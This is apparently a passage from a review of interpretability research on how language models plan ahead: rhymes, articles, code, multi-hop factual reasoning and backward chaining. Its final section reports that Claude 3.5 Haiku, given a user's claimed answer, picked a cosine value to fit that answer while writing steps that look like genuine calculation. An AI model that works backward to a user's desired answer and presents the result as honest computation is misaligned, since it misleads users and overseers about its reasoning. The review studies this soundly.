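They next turned the steering off and replaced the outputs of only two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, with the outputs those heads had produced under steering. The score was the logit difference, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable "sun" is than "every". It was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with steering, and 4.61 with only the two heads changed. In other words, "every" began about 13 times as probable as "sun", and changing two heads made "sun" about 100 times as probable as "every". The share of the steering effect that the heads recovered is

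(4.61 − (−2.6)) / (5.48 − (−2.6)) = 7.21 / 8.08 ≈ 89%

In the other three couplets, the shares were 59%, 66% and 93%. In the 66% case, the model still slightly preferred its original word after the change. The examples come from points where steering had a large effect, so they show that this route exists, but not how much an average line depends on it.

From every position in the second line, the two heads attend only to the cue word and the line break. They contribute substantially to the prediction at just some of these positions, usually towards the end of the line. The rhyme is therefore available throughout the line, but the model mostly uses it near the end.

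At the line break, Gemma2 9B seems to store a rhyme family more than a particular word. Maar and colleagues found a feature that is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the line break after the first line of a couplet, where a rhyme is still to come, but not on the one after the second line. Steering between "night" and "light", two words in the same family, shifted the probability of either word by at most 20 percentage points. In Gemma3 27B the limit was 50 points. They suggest that planning for a specific word, as Haiku seems to do with "rabbit", may need a larger model.

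### Rhyme information at the line break

Ma and Rui examined 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model complete 1,200 couplets whose first lines came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. They then trained linear probes on 1,000 of these couplets to predict the rhyme word the model would write, and tested the probes on the other 200.

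The rhyme word came an average of eight tokens after the line break. Probes at the line break predicted it far better than the probes on ordinary text, which had failed at that distance. But most ordinary text has no earlier word that determines the sound of a later one, so the better predictions could come from a plan for the rhyme word or just from a copy of the cue word's sound.

Ma and Rui also compared the line break with the first word of the second line. If the model only carried the first line's content forward, the two positions should do about equally well. In Gemma-3 the line break had an advantage at every size, rising from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. The largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models also had a clear advantage, but models in those families with up to 8 billion parameters had none distinguishable from zero. Ma and Rui used the layer with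 the biggest gap for each model, which favours finding a gap, but the growth with size is still notable.

### Replacing the line break's activations

For the patching experiments, Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of prompts in which the first lines differed only in a cue word of similar meaning, such as "fright" and "fear". This avoids much of the problem that a patch can carry a line's subject along with its rhyme. They replaced activations in one run with those from the other and counted how often the second line took the other prompt's rhyme. Each model wrote 20 completions per pair. The table gives the results for seven of the models when the researchers replaced the activations at every layer of one token:

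| Model | Cue word replaced | Line break replaced (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% (3–14%) |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% (3–14%) |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% (0–5%) |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% (0–4%) |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% (57–75%) |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% (0–4%) |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% (1–7%) |

Replacing the cue word changed the rhyme in most models, but replacing the line break had a large effect only in Gemma-3-27B. A probe can read rhyme information at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but swapping that information barely affects the rhyme.

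Ma and Rui write in a caption that Gemma-3-27B is the only model whose interval for the line break excludes zero, but the intervals they report for seven other models also exclude zero, including three Qwen3 models at 7%. The patch may not have caused these small effects. With the type of interval they used, two hits in 100 completions are enough to exclude zero, and a few lines could end in the other rhyme by chance without a patch. The patched results should instead be compared with how often unpatched runs produce the other rhyme. The calculation also treats the 100 completions as independent, although they come from only five pairs of prompts.

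Replacing one layer at a time shows how rhyme information moves through Gemma-3-27B. In the early layers, intervening at the cue word changes the rhyme, but intervening at the line break does not. Around layer 30, the effect of the cue word drops sharply and that of the line break rises, peaking at 63% at layer 33. Later positions then get the rhyme from the line break instead of the cue word, a change Ma and Rui call a handoff. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B show no such change, and the cue word remains the effective place to intervene throughout.

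The 63% peak has a 95% interval of 48% to 78%, which Ma and Rui calculated by resampling the prompt pairs to allow for dependence between completions from the same pair. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, and five pairs are too few to say how the model behaves across different kinds of verse. A larger steering experiment, with ten rhyme families and 20 test prompts for each combination of rhymes, provides some reassurance. Steering Gemma-3-27B at the line break between layers 30 and 40 produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time, but steering had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

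### Five heads behind the handoff

Ma and Rui investigated how information about the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B. They ranked the attention heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the line break to the cue word. Changing any one head's output had no measurable effect, and changing the top three together had almost none. Changing the top five produced the other rhyme in 46% of completions, compared with 63% when they replaced the line break's whole activation at the best layer.

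The heads' outputs in the other run could also have reflected differences elsewhere in the prompt. A stricter test, called path patching, isolates the information the heads take from the cue word. The researchers first ran the original prompt with only the cue word's activation replaced, and recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break. They then ran the unmodified prompt with those outputs inserted. The other rhyme appeared in 57% of completions, which is 90% of the 63% reference rate. Randomly chosen heads and the feed-forward blocks at the line break had no effect.

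The 90% figure is imprecise, since both rates come from the same five pairs and the interval for the ratio extends above 100%. Still, the increase from almost none to about half of the completions, with no effect from the random heads, suggests that these heads probably carry much of the rhyme information to the line break. They differ from the two heads in Gemma2 9B, which carry rhyme information from the end of the first line to words in the second.

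This is good evidence for the causal claim in one model. It doesn't establish the strongest claim, because Ma and Rui scored only the final rhyme. Their prompts already contained the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the patch could not change how the line began.

### A stored plan or a changed cue

Maar and colleagues argue that steering has predictable effects only if the model already has a plan. This is reasonable for steering at the line break, but much less so at the cue word. Suppose a model has no plan and attends to the first line only when it has to produce a rhyme. If the first line ends in "sick" and researchers steer the activation there towards "pain", the model will retrieve something like "pain" and write "rain". Steering changes the word the model has to rhyme with, so it produces the predicted result even without a plan.

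This is especially likely in early layers, because an activation there still mostly represents the word itself. One of Ma and Rui's successful patches replaced "dark" with "night" after the network's first layer, and the second line then ended in "light". This patch is close to editing the prompt, and it changes everything that later positions read from the cue word, including whatever the line break would have stored. Patching the line break instead leaves the original cue word in place for later heads to read.

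Among the models both papers tested, they agree on which ones respond at the line break. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the cue word, but found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma2 9B, and found a large effect only in Gemma3 27B. So Maar and colleagues' result for every model mostly concerns steering the cue word, while Ma and Rui's result for one model concerns a copy of the rhyme at the line break. We therefore can't infer how many models store a plan from how many can be steered at the cue word.

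The regeneration test still matters because pure improvisation doesn't explain why the words before the rhyme change too. A model could change them without a stored plan at the line break by repeatedly attending to the cue word as it writes. At "enduring", for example, its attention heads could retrieve the sound of "brick" and favour "every" because "every trick" would make a good ending. This would be short-range planning that begins partway through the line. It would fit the finding that all the models have above-chance regeneration scores but most show no effect at the line break.

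This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it for every model. Hanna and Ameisen found that even large Qwen3 models seldom plan far ahead in couplets, and Nainani and colleagues report that Gemma-2-2B completes the carrot couplet by improvising. The regeneration test can detect preparation of one or two words that their methods would miss or not count. It also averages over many lines, so a model could score above chance even if it prepared only some of its rhymes.

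A patch at the line break can also fail because the model can still get the rhyme from the cue word. Maar and colleagues showed this redundancy in Gemma3 27B by blocking attention to one or both positions. The model still rhymed well when it could attend to either position, but not when both were blocked, although only the unblocked model reached the highest regeneration score. Blocking attention to the cue word during the second line in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B would show whether those models can use the rhyme information at their line breaks instead.

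Jacopin looked for a planning site in Gemma 2 2B using prompts that had the model write the whole last line. Pairs of poems differed only in the final word of the third line. Replacing every layer's activation at the next line break with the other poem's switched the rhyme to that poem's in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. Chance could easily explain this difference. The two poems' activations differed at the line break, so it held some information about the word before it. Gemma 2 2B rhymes in fewer than half of its lines on such prompts, which limits how many a patch could redirect, but the experiment could have detected a change in as few as 1.4% of lines.

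In a separate test, Jacopin injected a feature for "around" at the same line break. The model began its new line with "around" in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme did not reliably shift. A strong intervention at the line break can therefore affect the next word without lasting to the end of the line. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) had earlier reported a replication of Haiku's planning site in small models. Its July 2026 revision corrects that claim, because the effective position was the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyme, and not the line break.

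Size alone doesn't determine which models use the line break. Gemma2 9B responds strongly to steering there, while Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B show almost no effect when researchers replace the activations at that position. Something in the architecture or training of some Gemma models may lead them to use the line break, but neither paper identifies it. Maar and colleagues also leave open whether using the line break helps these models plan better, since models that don't use it can still rhyme well by using information from the cue word.

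## Articles, code and prose: planning outside verse

Rhyme gives a model an unusual reason to prepare a word early, but ordinary English often gives it a smaller one. "An" goes before a vowel sound and "a" before a consonant sound, so a model that is going to write "accountant" after the article has to choose "an" before it writes the noun.

### Choosing the article first

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and checked whether the next word was "an". They used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an", and put one completed example before each. Every model, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, got more than 80% of the "a" cases right. The smallest models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". Accuracy on "an" rose with size but did not pass 80% until 14 billion parameters.

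The small models could often produce the intended noun. When the researchers supplied the right article, most models did so in more than 60% of cases. The result was clearer in a second task, where "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue with "is 1". Given the correct verb, every model wrote the right number, but without it the smaller ones produced sentences like "there are 1 dog". Models with 8 billion parameters or more chose "is" correctly every time. Predicting a later word and using it to choose an earlier one are therefore separate abilities, and the second appears only in larger models.

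To see how the larger models choose the article, Hanna and Ameisen made attribution graphs with per-layer transcoders, a simpler relative of the cross-layer kind used on Haiku. In Qwen3 14B, features for "accountant" were active at "is", before the article, and fed into features that promote "an". The researchers then searched every prompt for such planning features. A feature qualified if it was active at the prompt's last word and either promoted the coming noun directly or responded to that noun in at least five of the ten text samples that activated the feature most strongly.

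The researchers set a model's planning features to zero where it had produced the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had produced the wrong one. Where "an" was correct, zeroing the features made it less likely and boosting them made it much more likely. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Neither intervention had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is so common that a model can produce it by default, without using information about the noun.

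Zeroing the features gives direct evidence that the model's own choice of "an" depends on them. It removes a representation the model formed by itself, without pushing features to the large negative values used on Haiku.

The "accountant" features might have raised the probability of "an" only because their output vectors pointed towards it. The researchers tested this by repeating the interventions while holding all the other features fixed. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the features now hurt as often as it helped. Much of the influence must therefore pass through later features, such as those that promote "an".

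Qwen3 4B and 8B seem to have an unreliable version of the same mechanism. When they wrongly chose "a", far fewer planning features were active than when they correctly chose "an". Boosting the few that were active often corrected the article. The mechanism doesn't extend to every language. In a Spanish version of the task with "el" and "la", no model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and the researchers found few planning features to alter.

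### Whether one word of lookahead is planning

Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires the planned word to come at least two tokens after the end of the input. In this task, the article comes first and the noun second, which is the shortest distance the definition allows.

Hanna and Ameisen argue that the model doesn't treat "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word that takes several tokens. If it did, writing "an" would be no more a plan than writing the first syllable of "accountant". Their evidence is that the same mechanism appears in "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1" is hardly a unit. They also tested Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, much as English has "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". On ten sentences, they swapped the planning features of one sentence for those of another. The smallest model then wrote the other sentence's measure word in about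 20% of cases, and the largest in 52%. When they held later features fixed, the effect was about half as large. Some of these measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, which may explain why so much of the effect remained.

The single-unit objection is therefore weak, but the task still involves very little planning. The model chooses between two words, and once it has the noun, a grammar rule determines which is right. The experiments show a later word helping to select an earlier one, which is a minimal form of backward planning, but they don't show a model comparing several ways of reaching the same word.

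### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested the same agreement between article and noun in question answering. They paired nouns that could answer similar questions but take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart". They built steering vectors as they had for rhymes, but from 13 questions that suggested each noun. They steered a token in or just after the question, before the prompt's "Answer:", so the model had not yet written anything when they intervened.

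In all 23 models, steering made the target noun more frequent and shifted the balance of "a" and "an" towards the article that matched it. Steering changed the noun less reliably than it had changed rhymes. On questions that strongly suggested one answer, steering towards the other noun recovered only a fraction of that noun's usual frequency.

Steering usually worked best at the last word of the question, and at the question mark only for some models and question types. This leaves the same doubt as steering at the cue word of a couplet. The mean over questions about eyes probably carries information about seeing as well as about the word "eye". Adding it may change the model's representation of the question, and the model may compute the noun only when it reaches "Answer:". The results show that the article depends on the answer, but they are weak evidence that the model had already stored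 that answer at the question's tokens.

A smaller experiment on Gemma3 27B tested whether steering changed the number in an answer only by changing the verb before it. After "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", the answer began "Now there". Steering at the question mark towards an answer of 1 made the model write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" into the prompt instead of steering, the model never wrote "1". The steering must therefore have changed the number by some means other than the verb.

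That example is far from typical. When the correct answer was 3, steering towards 1 produced "is" only 9.4% of the time. Each answer had ten test questions, so this one question could account for nearly all of those cases. Steering from 1 towards 3 changed the verb to "are" in 53% of cases but never changed the answer to 3, so the model may have represented only that the answer was plural.

### Longer phrases in couplets and stories

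Hanna and Ameisen also looked for planning over whole lines, using 985 opening lines of couplets. Qwen3 14B completed about 60% of them with a rhyme, or 80% counting rhymes that match only in the vowel. The graphs suggest that the rhyme has little influence on how the larger models start the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending become active and cause attention heads to retrieve the sound from the end of the first line. When the researchers boosted those features at the start of the second line, most models rhymed more than two tokens early.

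Replacing the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound made the larger models use the new rhyme up to 40% of the time. It also changed the words in between, but the changes did not suit the new rhyme. With steering still on, the model was just as likely to reach that rhyme from the original line as from the steered one. These models therefore showed forward planning on couplets but no clear backward planning.

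A few of Qwen3 14B's couplets involved features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" shortly before "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features while the models continued fragments of simple children's stories. They counted a success if the text contained the word, made sense up to that point, and had changed to prepare for it. Larger models did better, but even at 14 billion parameters only about 10% of the outputs met all three conditions. In one success, a boy "had a recurring dream". "Recurring" suits few nouns, so it is good evidence of preparation, much stronger than "in the" before "night", which could lead to almost any noun.

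### Planning and improvisation in code

Code offers more cases where an early token makes sense only because of a later one. Nainani and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B on short Python problems with tests that check the answer. They count a feature as planning only if it promotes a later token and removing it changes both that token and the tokens leading up to it.

Testing every feature at every layer and position would take millions of runs, so a procedure narrows the search. For each token the model writes, the procedure first finds a set of features that is enough to keep that token likely. From this set, it selects the features that promote some later token and groups those that promote the same token at the same position. It then subtracts each group and lets the model continue writing. If the output meets the definition of planning, the procedure works backwards to find where the plan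 first appeared. If a group matters only just before its token, the procedure labels it improvisation.

For the carrot couplet, the instruction-tuned model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no features met the definition of planning. Features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, where features for sounds combined with features for compulsion, as in "had to grab", to select "habit".

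The researchers then took 60 programming problems that the instruction-tuned model solves. They labelled 13 as planning (22%) and 11 as improvisation (18%), and 36 received neither label. The model also switched between planning and improvisation within a single program, so one label per problem is a simplification.

One of the planning cases asks for a function that sorts pairs of school subjects and marks by the mark. The model had written "return sorted(marks" and completed it with ", key=lambda x: x[1])". The last part tells Python to sort by item 1, which is the second item because Python counts from 0. The steps were as follows:

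1. At "sorted", in the first layer, a feature is active that promotes "1" more than any other token.
2. The model writes the opening bracket and "marks".
3. It now has to choose between a comma, which allows a sorting rule, and a closing bracket. It writes the comma.
4. It writes "key", "=", "lambda", "x", ":", "x" and "[", and then "1", eight tokens after the comma.

When the researchers suppressed features for "1", the model closed the bracket at step 3 and the function ended. The program then sorted by subject name and failed its tests.

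This satisfies the definition, but the feature may not represent a decision about this problem. It appears in the first layer, where the network has barely processed the instructions, and Python code often pairs "sorted" with a rule ending in "x[1]", so the feature could be a fixed association between the two. Testing a prompt that asks for a sort by the third item would help distinguish these explanations, because a real plan should then promote "2".

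In another case, a formula for tetrahedral numbers, the model seems to plan further ahead. A feature at a word in the instructions promotes the "2" in "n + 2", and without that feature the model writes a different, incorrect formula. However, the paper's main text gives the suppressed token as "2", while its appendix lists "1", which already appears in the prompt. If the token is "1", the case would count as "can't say" under the researchers' own rule for tokens that appear in the prompt.

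### What instruction tuning changes

The base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. If its six failures had been distributed at random among the 24 problems, all six would have been on planning problems only about 1% of the time. But the planning problems may simply be harder, and the comparison includes only problems that the tuned model could solve.

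Nainani and colleagues found planning features in the base model too, including on problems it got wrong. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features produced the right answer. This suggests that tuning helped the model choose between plans it could already form.

Instruction tuning did not improve Qwen3's results on every task. Hanna and Ameisen found that base models were slightly better than tuned ones at choosing "an", while tuned models were much better at choosing "is" or "are", although the base models could also work out the number. They attribute the difference to the data, since the article task resembles ordinary text and instruction tuning puts more weight on mathematics. Maar and colleagues found that tuning strengthened the effect of steering on neutral questions, as it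 had strengthened most of their measures for rhyme, but the pattern was unclear on questions that suggested one answer. These results are good evidence that planning does not begin with instruction tuning, and that tuning makes it more effective on some tasks.

### Stories and longer programs

In the clearest of these experiments, the planned word comes one to about eight tokens after the word it influences. Two studies from 2026 examine planning over much longer distances, but their evidence is weaker.

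*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* measures lookahead in story events. Four open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 stories, and another model marked the main events and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the outside world. At the end of each event, probes on the activations could predict the types of at least the next four events better than base rates would. The probes clearly outperformed predictors given only the story so far on the next event, but the two did about equally well on later events.

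The researchers then steered OLMo 3.1 32B along the direction that predicted a change in the relationship between characters. Strong steering could raise or lower the share of such events, but it made the writing somewhat worse. Steering did not have this effect on Gemma 4 31B in a pilot, although that model's next event was just as easy to predict. The researchers also steered at every token, which could have kept pushing the story towards relationships without altering any stored plan for the next event.

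Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, studied two models that repair software by reading files, editing code and running tests over dozens of steps. From the activations at one step, their probes predicted whether the program would pass its tests, among other properties, up to about 25 steps later. That is much further ahead than any of the causal experiments tested, but the agents often made only two edits per run. The program may not have changed in those 25 steps, or the probe may have picked up how hard the problem is. In either case, the probe could predict better than chance even if the model did not represent its future edits.

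## Multi-hop reasoning and what it shows about planning

To choose "an" before "accountant", a model has to infer the noun from "someone who handles financial records", and then the article from the noun, in one forward pass. Models chain steps similarly when they answer factual questions by multi-hop reasoning, which means reaching an answer through an intermediate fact that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Multi-hop reasoning is easy to confuse with planning because in both cases the model represents a word it hasn't written.

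### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". Haiku could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

The attribution graph, made in the same way as the one for the couplet, contained both a direct route from Dallas to Austin and a longer one through Texas. On the longer route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated a group labelled "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" groups together activated features that promote "Austin" as the next word.

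The researchers then suppressed each group of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but had little effect on the Texas ones. When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" features, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Haiku therefore handles the two halves of the question through largely separate features, which memorisation of the sentence would not explain.

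In a further test, Lindsey and colleagues took the California features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and injected them into the original prompt while suppressing the Texas features. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". A direct link between Dallas and Austin can't account for that answer, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Some other swaps, in which the injected place was not a US state, needed a stronger injection, and they suggest that the features of those places fit less naturally into the circuit. As with "rabbit", the interventions show that the route through the state can control the answer, but not how much that route and the direct link each contributed to the original answer.

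### Why "Texas" is not a plan

The Texas features resemble the "rabbit" features in the couplet, since each group represents a word that is not in the prompt and changing either group changes the output. But Haiku uses the Texas features to choose the next token. Neither "Texas" nor "Austin" counts as planned under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, because Haiku doesn't need to write "Texas" and "Austin" is itself the next token.

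"Early" can refer to the order of the layers or the order of the text. In the Dallas circuit, Texas comes before Austin in the layers of a single forward pass, which shows that a model can perform one step after another before it outputs a token. Planning concerns the order of the text, as when Haiku represents "rabbit" at the line break and writes it seven words later. Planning may use the ability to compute in steps, as it did in the small transformer that worked backward through a tree, one edge per layer. But a model could have this ability and never use it to prepare anything beyond the next token.

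### Finding the intermediate step in other models

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues had earlier looked for such steps in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, 2024). They used 45,595 prompts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The singer, Stevie Wonder, is the intermediate answer that connects the two facts, called the bridge entity.

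To test the first hop, they converted the activation at the end of the description directly into word probabilities, which the model normally does only after its last layer. They checked whether "Stevie" was more probable than when the prompt named a different song, "Thriller". At the best layer, it was more probable in 71% of cases for the smallest model and 78% for the largest, compared with 50% by chance.

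Researchers tested the second hop by nudging the activation in the direction that made "Stevie" more probable. If the model was using the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder, its answer should have moved closer to the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in 64% of cases for the smallest model and 61% for the largest. Although larger models were better at identifying the bridge entity, they were no better at using it.

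Both tests succeeded in up to 46% of cases for the smallest model, compared with 25% expected by chance. But two independent tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed about 45% of the time, so the combined figure adds little to the separate ones. Results also varied widely by question type. When the prompt asked for the anthem of a country led by a named president, both tests succeeded in 66% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the type of comparison.

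Models may skip the intermediate step on some questions. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, read activations in a similar way in Llama 3 3B. When the model gave the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared in the layers before the answer. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director. The model tended to answer directly when a single fixed shift could turn the input's vector into the answer's vector. A second decoding method and an intervention experiment supported the distinction, so the failure to find the director is probably not just a flaw in the first method.

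A correct answer to a two-hop question is therefore weak evidence of two-hop reasoning, much as a good rhyme is weak evidence of planning.

### Ruling out shortcuts

A model might take a shortcut by guessing the answer from part of the question. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) checked for this with incomplete prompts. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they also tried "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is", and discarded the question if a model answered "Yoko Ono" to either. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) extends the dataset to several languages and includes similar checks, such as "What is the capital of Stephen Harper?" These checks can't detect whether a model has memorised the answer to the complete question.

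In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used invented facts to rule out memorisation. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on statements about fictional characters, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 such pairs, the training also included questions that required both facts, to teach the models to combine them. For another 243 pairs, the models were trained only on the separate facts.

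On these 243 pairs, the models recalled the individual facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. They did better when both invented facts had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

Models could also combine an invented fact with one from their original training. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language was Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language. This is strong evidence of two-hop reasoning, because Kevin is fictional and no earlier training text could have contained the answer.

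### Second hops that come too late

Biran and colleagues proposed a reason why a model may store both facts and still fail to combine them. A forward pass goes through the layers only once. If the model identifies John Lennon in a middle layer, but the layers that could supply his wife's name come earlier, the second lookup is no longer possible.

To find out when each step happens, the researchers inserted activations into a separate prompt that led the model to name and describe an entity. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first became readable at the end of "Imagine" around layer 8 on average, for questions the model answered correctly. The final answer became readable at the end of the prompt around layer 17. When they blocked attention between the two positions, the model often stopped answering correctly, which supports the idea that the second step uses information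 from the first.

Back-patching is meant to give the model more layers to work with by copying an activation from a later layer into an earlier one and continuing the pass from there. It produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions that models had got wrong despite getting both facts right separately. But a question counted as a success if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has nearly 500 possible pairs, so some successes may be luck. Also, only four of the six models showed the bridge entity appearing later in failed questions than in successful ones.

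Balesni and colleagues tested the explanation more directly in Llama 3 8B. They trained the first fact of each pair into lower layers and the second into higher ones, so the facts were in the right order for a single forward pass. The model still could not combine them. They point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by accident, so wrong ordering alone would not reduce accuracy to chance. Late second hops may explain some failures, but probably not all of them.

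Results on longer questions are harder to reconcile with a strict sequence of steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied questions of up to four hops. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer first became readable at the end of the prompt at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity became readable at the question's subject, at layer 5.6. They found no such reversal on two-hop questions. They suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select the answer from them.

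Decoding from early layers is noisy, so the exact order is uncertain. Even if the order is right, it isn't evidence of planning, because an answer that appears in an early layer may be only the next word the model will write.

### How many hops without written reasoning

Khandelwal and Pavlick took the questions for which a model could answer every step separately and measured the share it still got wrong, called the compositionality gap. On four tasks, the gap fell from 72% for Llama 3 1B to 39% for the 405-billion-parameter version. Most of the improvement came at smaller sizes, and there was none between the 70-billion-parameter model and the instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter model.

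In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models on longer chains, with the models' written reasoning turned off. Each chain combined one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database. For example, "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" takes two hops. The researchers removed chains in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that were not neighbours in the chain, or in which one entity's name contained the name of a later one.

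When the facts had to come from memory, they used only chains for which the model could answer every single step. When they supplied the facts in the prompt, they gave the entities invented names and added 16 other chains as decoys. The results for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron were:

| Hops | Facts from memory | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37–64% | 100% |
| 4 | at most 12% | 81% for Kimi |
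| 6 | 2–6% | 4–29% |

Models can therefore follow several hops in one pass when the prompt supplies the facts, but they are unreliable at even two hops when they have to recall the facts from memory. When the prompt supplied the facts using real names, accuracy at six hops rose to between 36% and 71%. Models could then use both the prompt and their memory, but real names may also allow shortcuts that the filters missed.

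The same models did much worse on random graphs of 50 to 60 nodes. They named a neighbour of a given node correctly 99% to 100% of the time, but a node exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. Finding a node two steps away is harder than following a chain, because the model must also rule out direct neighbours. Detkov and colleagues did not test closed models, so their figures don't show how well the strongest ones perform.

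These limits matter for planning that works back from a distant goal through a series of remembered facts, each depending on the last. They are less of an obstacle to planning a rhyme, where getting from the sound of "grab it" to "rabbit" and then to "like a" takes only a few steps. A model can also continue planning at later tokens.

### An intermediate result that the model also writes

An intermediate step is harder to distinguish from a plan if the model later writes the intermediate result. Suppose Haiku completes the Dallas prompt with "Austin, Texas". The Texas features help select "Austin", and "Texas" appears two tokens later. Replacing those features with California's might produce "Sacramento, California".

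That result would seem to satisfy both parts of Hanna and Ameisen's definition even if Haiku had not prepared to write "California". The swap would have changed both the later word and the one leading up to it, but the state's name would be a natural continuation once Haiku had written "Sacramento".

Researchers could test this by making the same swap while forcing the model to write "Austin," as before. If the model still writes "Texas" next, the swap probably affected the state's name only through the city's name. If it writes "California", the earlier activation influenced the later word by another route. Even then, the model might only have reused a fact it had computed for the question.

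A better test of planning is whether the model chose the earlier word because of what would follow. "Austin" is the correct answer whether or not the model then names the state, so the model can use Texas as an intermediate step without planning to write it. "An" is correct only because "accountant" follows it, so in that case the noun is both an intermediate result and a planned word.

Adding an adjective would make the test stricter. If the model is going to write "a skilled accountant", the profession is the same but the article has to be "a". A model that still wrote "an" would be relying on an association with "accountant", while one that wrote "a" would be using the word that comes next.

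## Working backward from an answer in arithmetic and diagnosis

On the Dallas prompt, Haiku went from the facts in the question to an answer. Reasoning can also run backward, from a conclusion to whatever would support it. Lindsey and colleagues found Haiku doing this in an arithmetic problem after a user had told it the answer. They also traced a medical diagnosis that looks similar, but the direction of the reasoning there is harder to establish.

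### Backward chaining in rule-based programs

The idea comes from classical AI, where programs applied hand-written rules. A program can use a rule such as "if A and B, then C" in two ways. In forward chaining, it starts from the facts. If it has A and B, it concludes C, adds C to its facts, and looks for other rules that now apply. In backward chaining, it starts from C as a hypothesis or goal. It finds the rules that conclude C, makes A and B its new goals, and continues until it reaches something it can look up or ask about.

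MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, used backward chaining to identify the bacteria behind severe infections and recommend antibiotics. A similar program for pregnant patients might contain two simplified rules about preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure:

- If a patient is more than 20 weeks pregnant, has newly high blood pressure and has protein in her urine, then she has preeclampsia.
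- If a laboratory test finds more than 300 milligrams of protein in a day's urine, then she has protein in her urine.

To test the hypothesis of preeclampsia, the program turns its three conditions into goals. The patient's record confirms two of them, pregnancy and high blood pressure. The third is protein in the urine, which a rule infers from a laboratory test. No result is on file, so the program asks the doctor for one. The hypothesis prompts this question, since the patient has reported nothing about her urine. If the test is negative, these rules no longer support preeclampsia, and the program tests another hypothesis.

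The program picks each step because it would support a conclusion, and it checks that the step is true before accepting that conclusion. A language model could pick steps the same way without checking that they are true.

### A cosine chosen to fit the user's answer

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5. The user in the prompt said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku had no calculator and can't work out that cosine, at least not directly. It wrote out a series of steps anyway, used 0.8 as the cosine, and arrived at 4.

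A reader can't tell from the number alone how Haiku got it. With the angle in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8, so someone who checked the step with a calculator might conclude that Haiku had calculated the cosine and rounded it.

An honest calculation would find the cosine c first and then multiply it by 5. Working backward from the user's answer means solving for c instead:

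5 × c = 4, so c = 4 / 5 = 0.8

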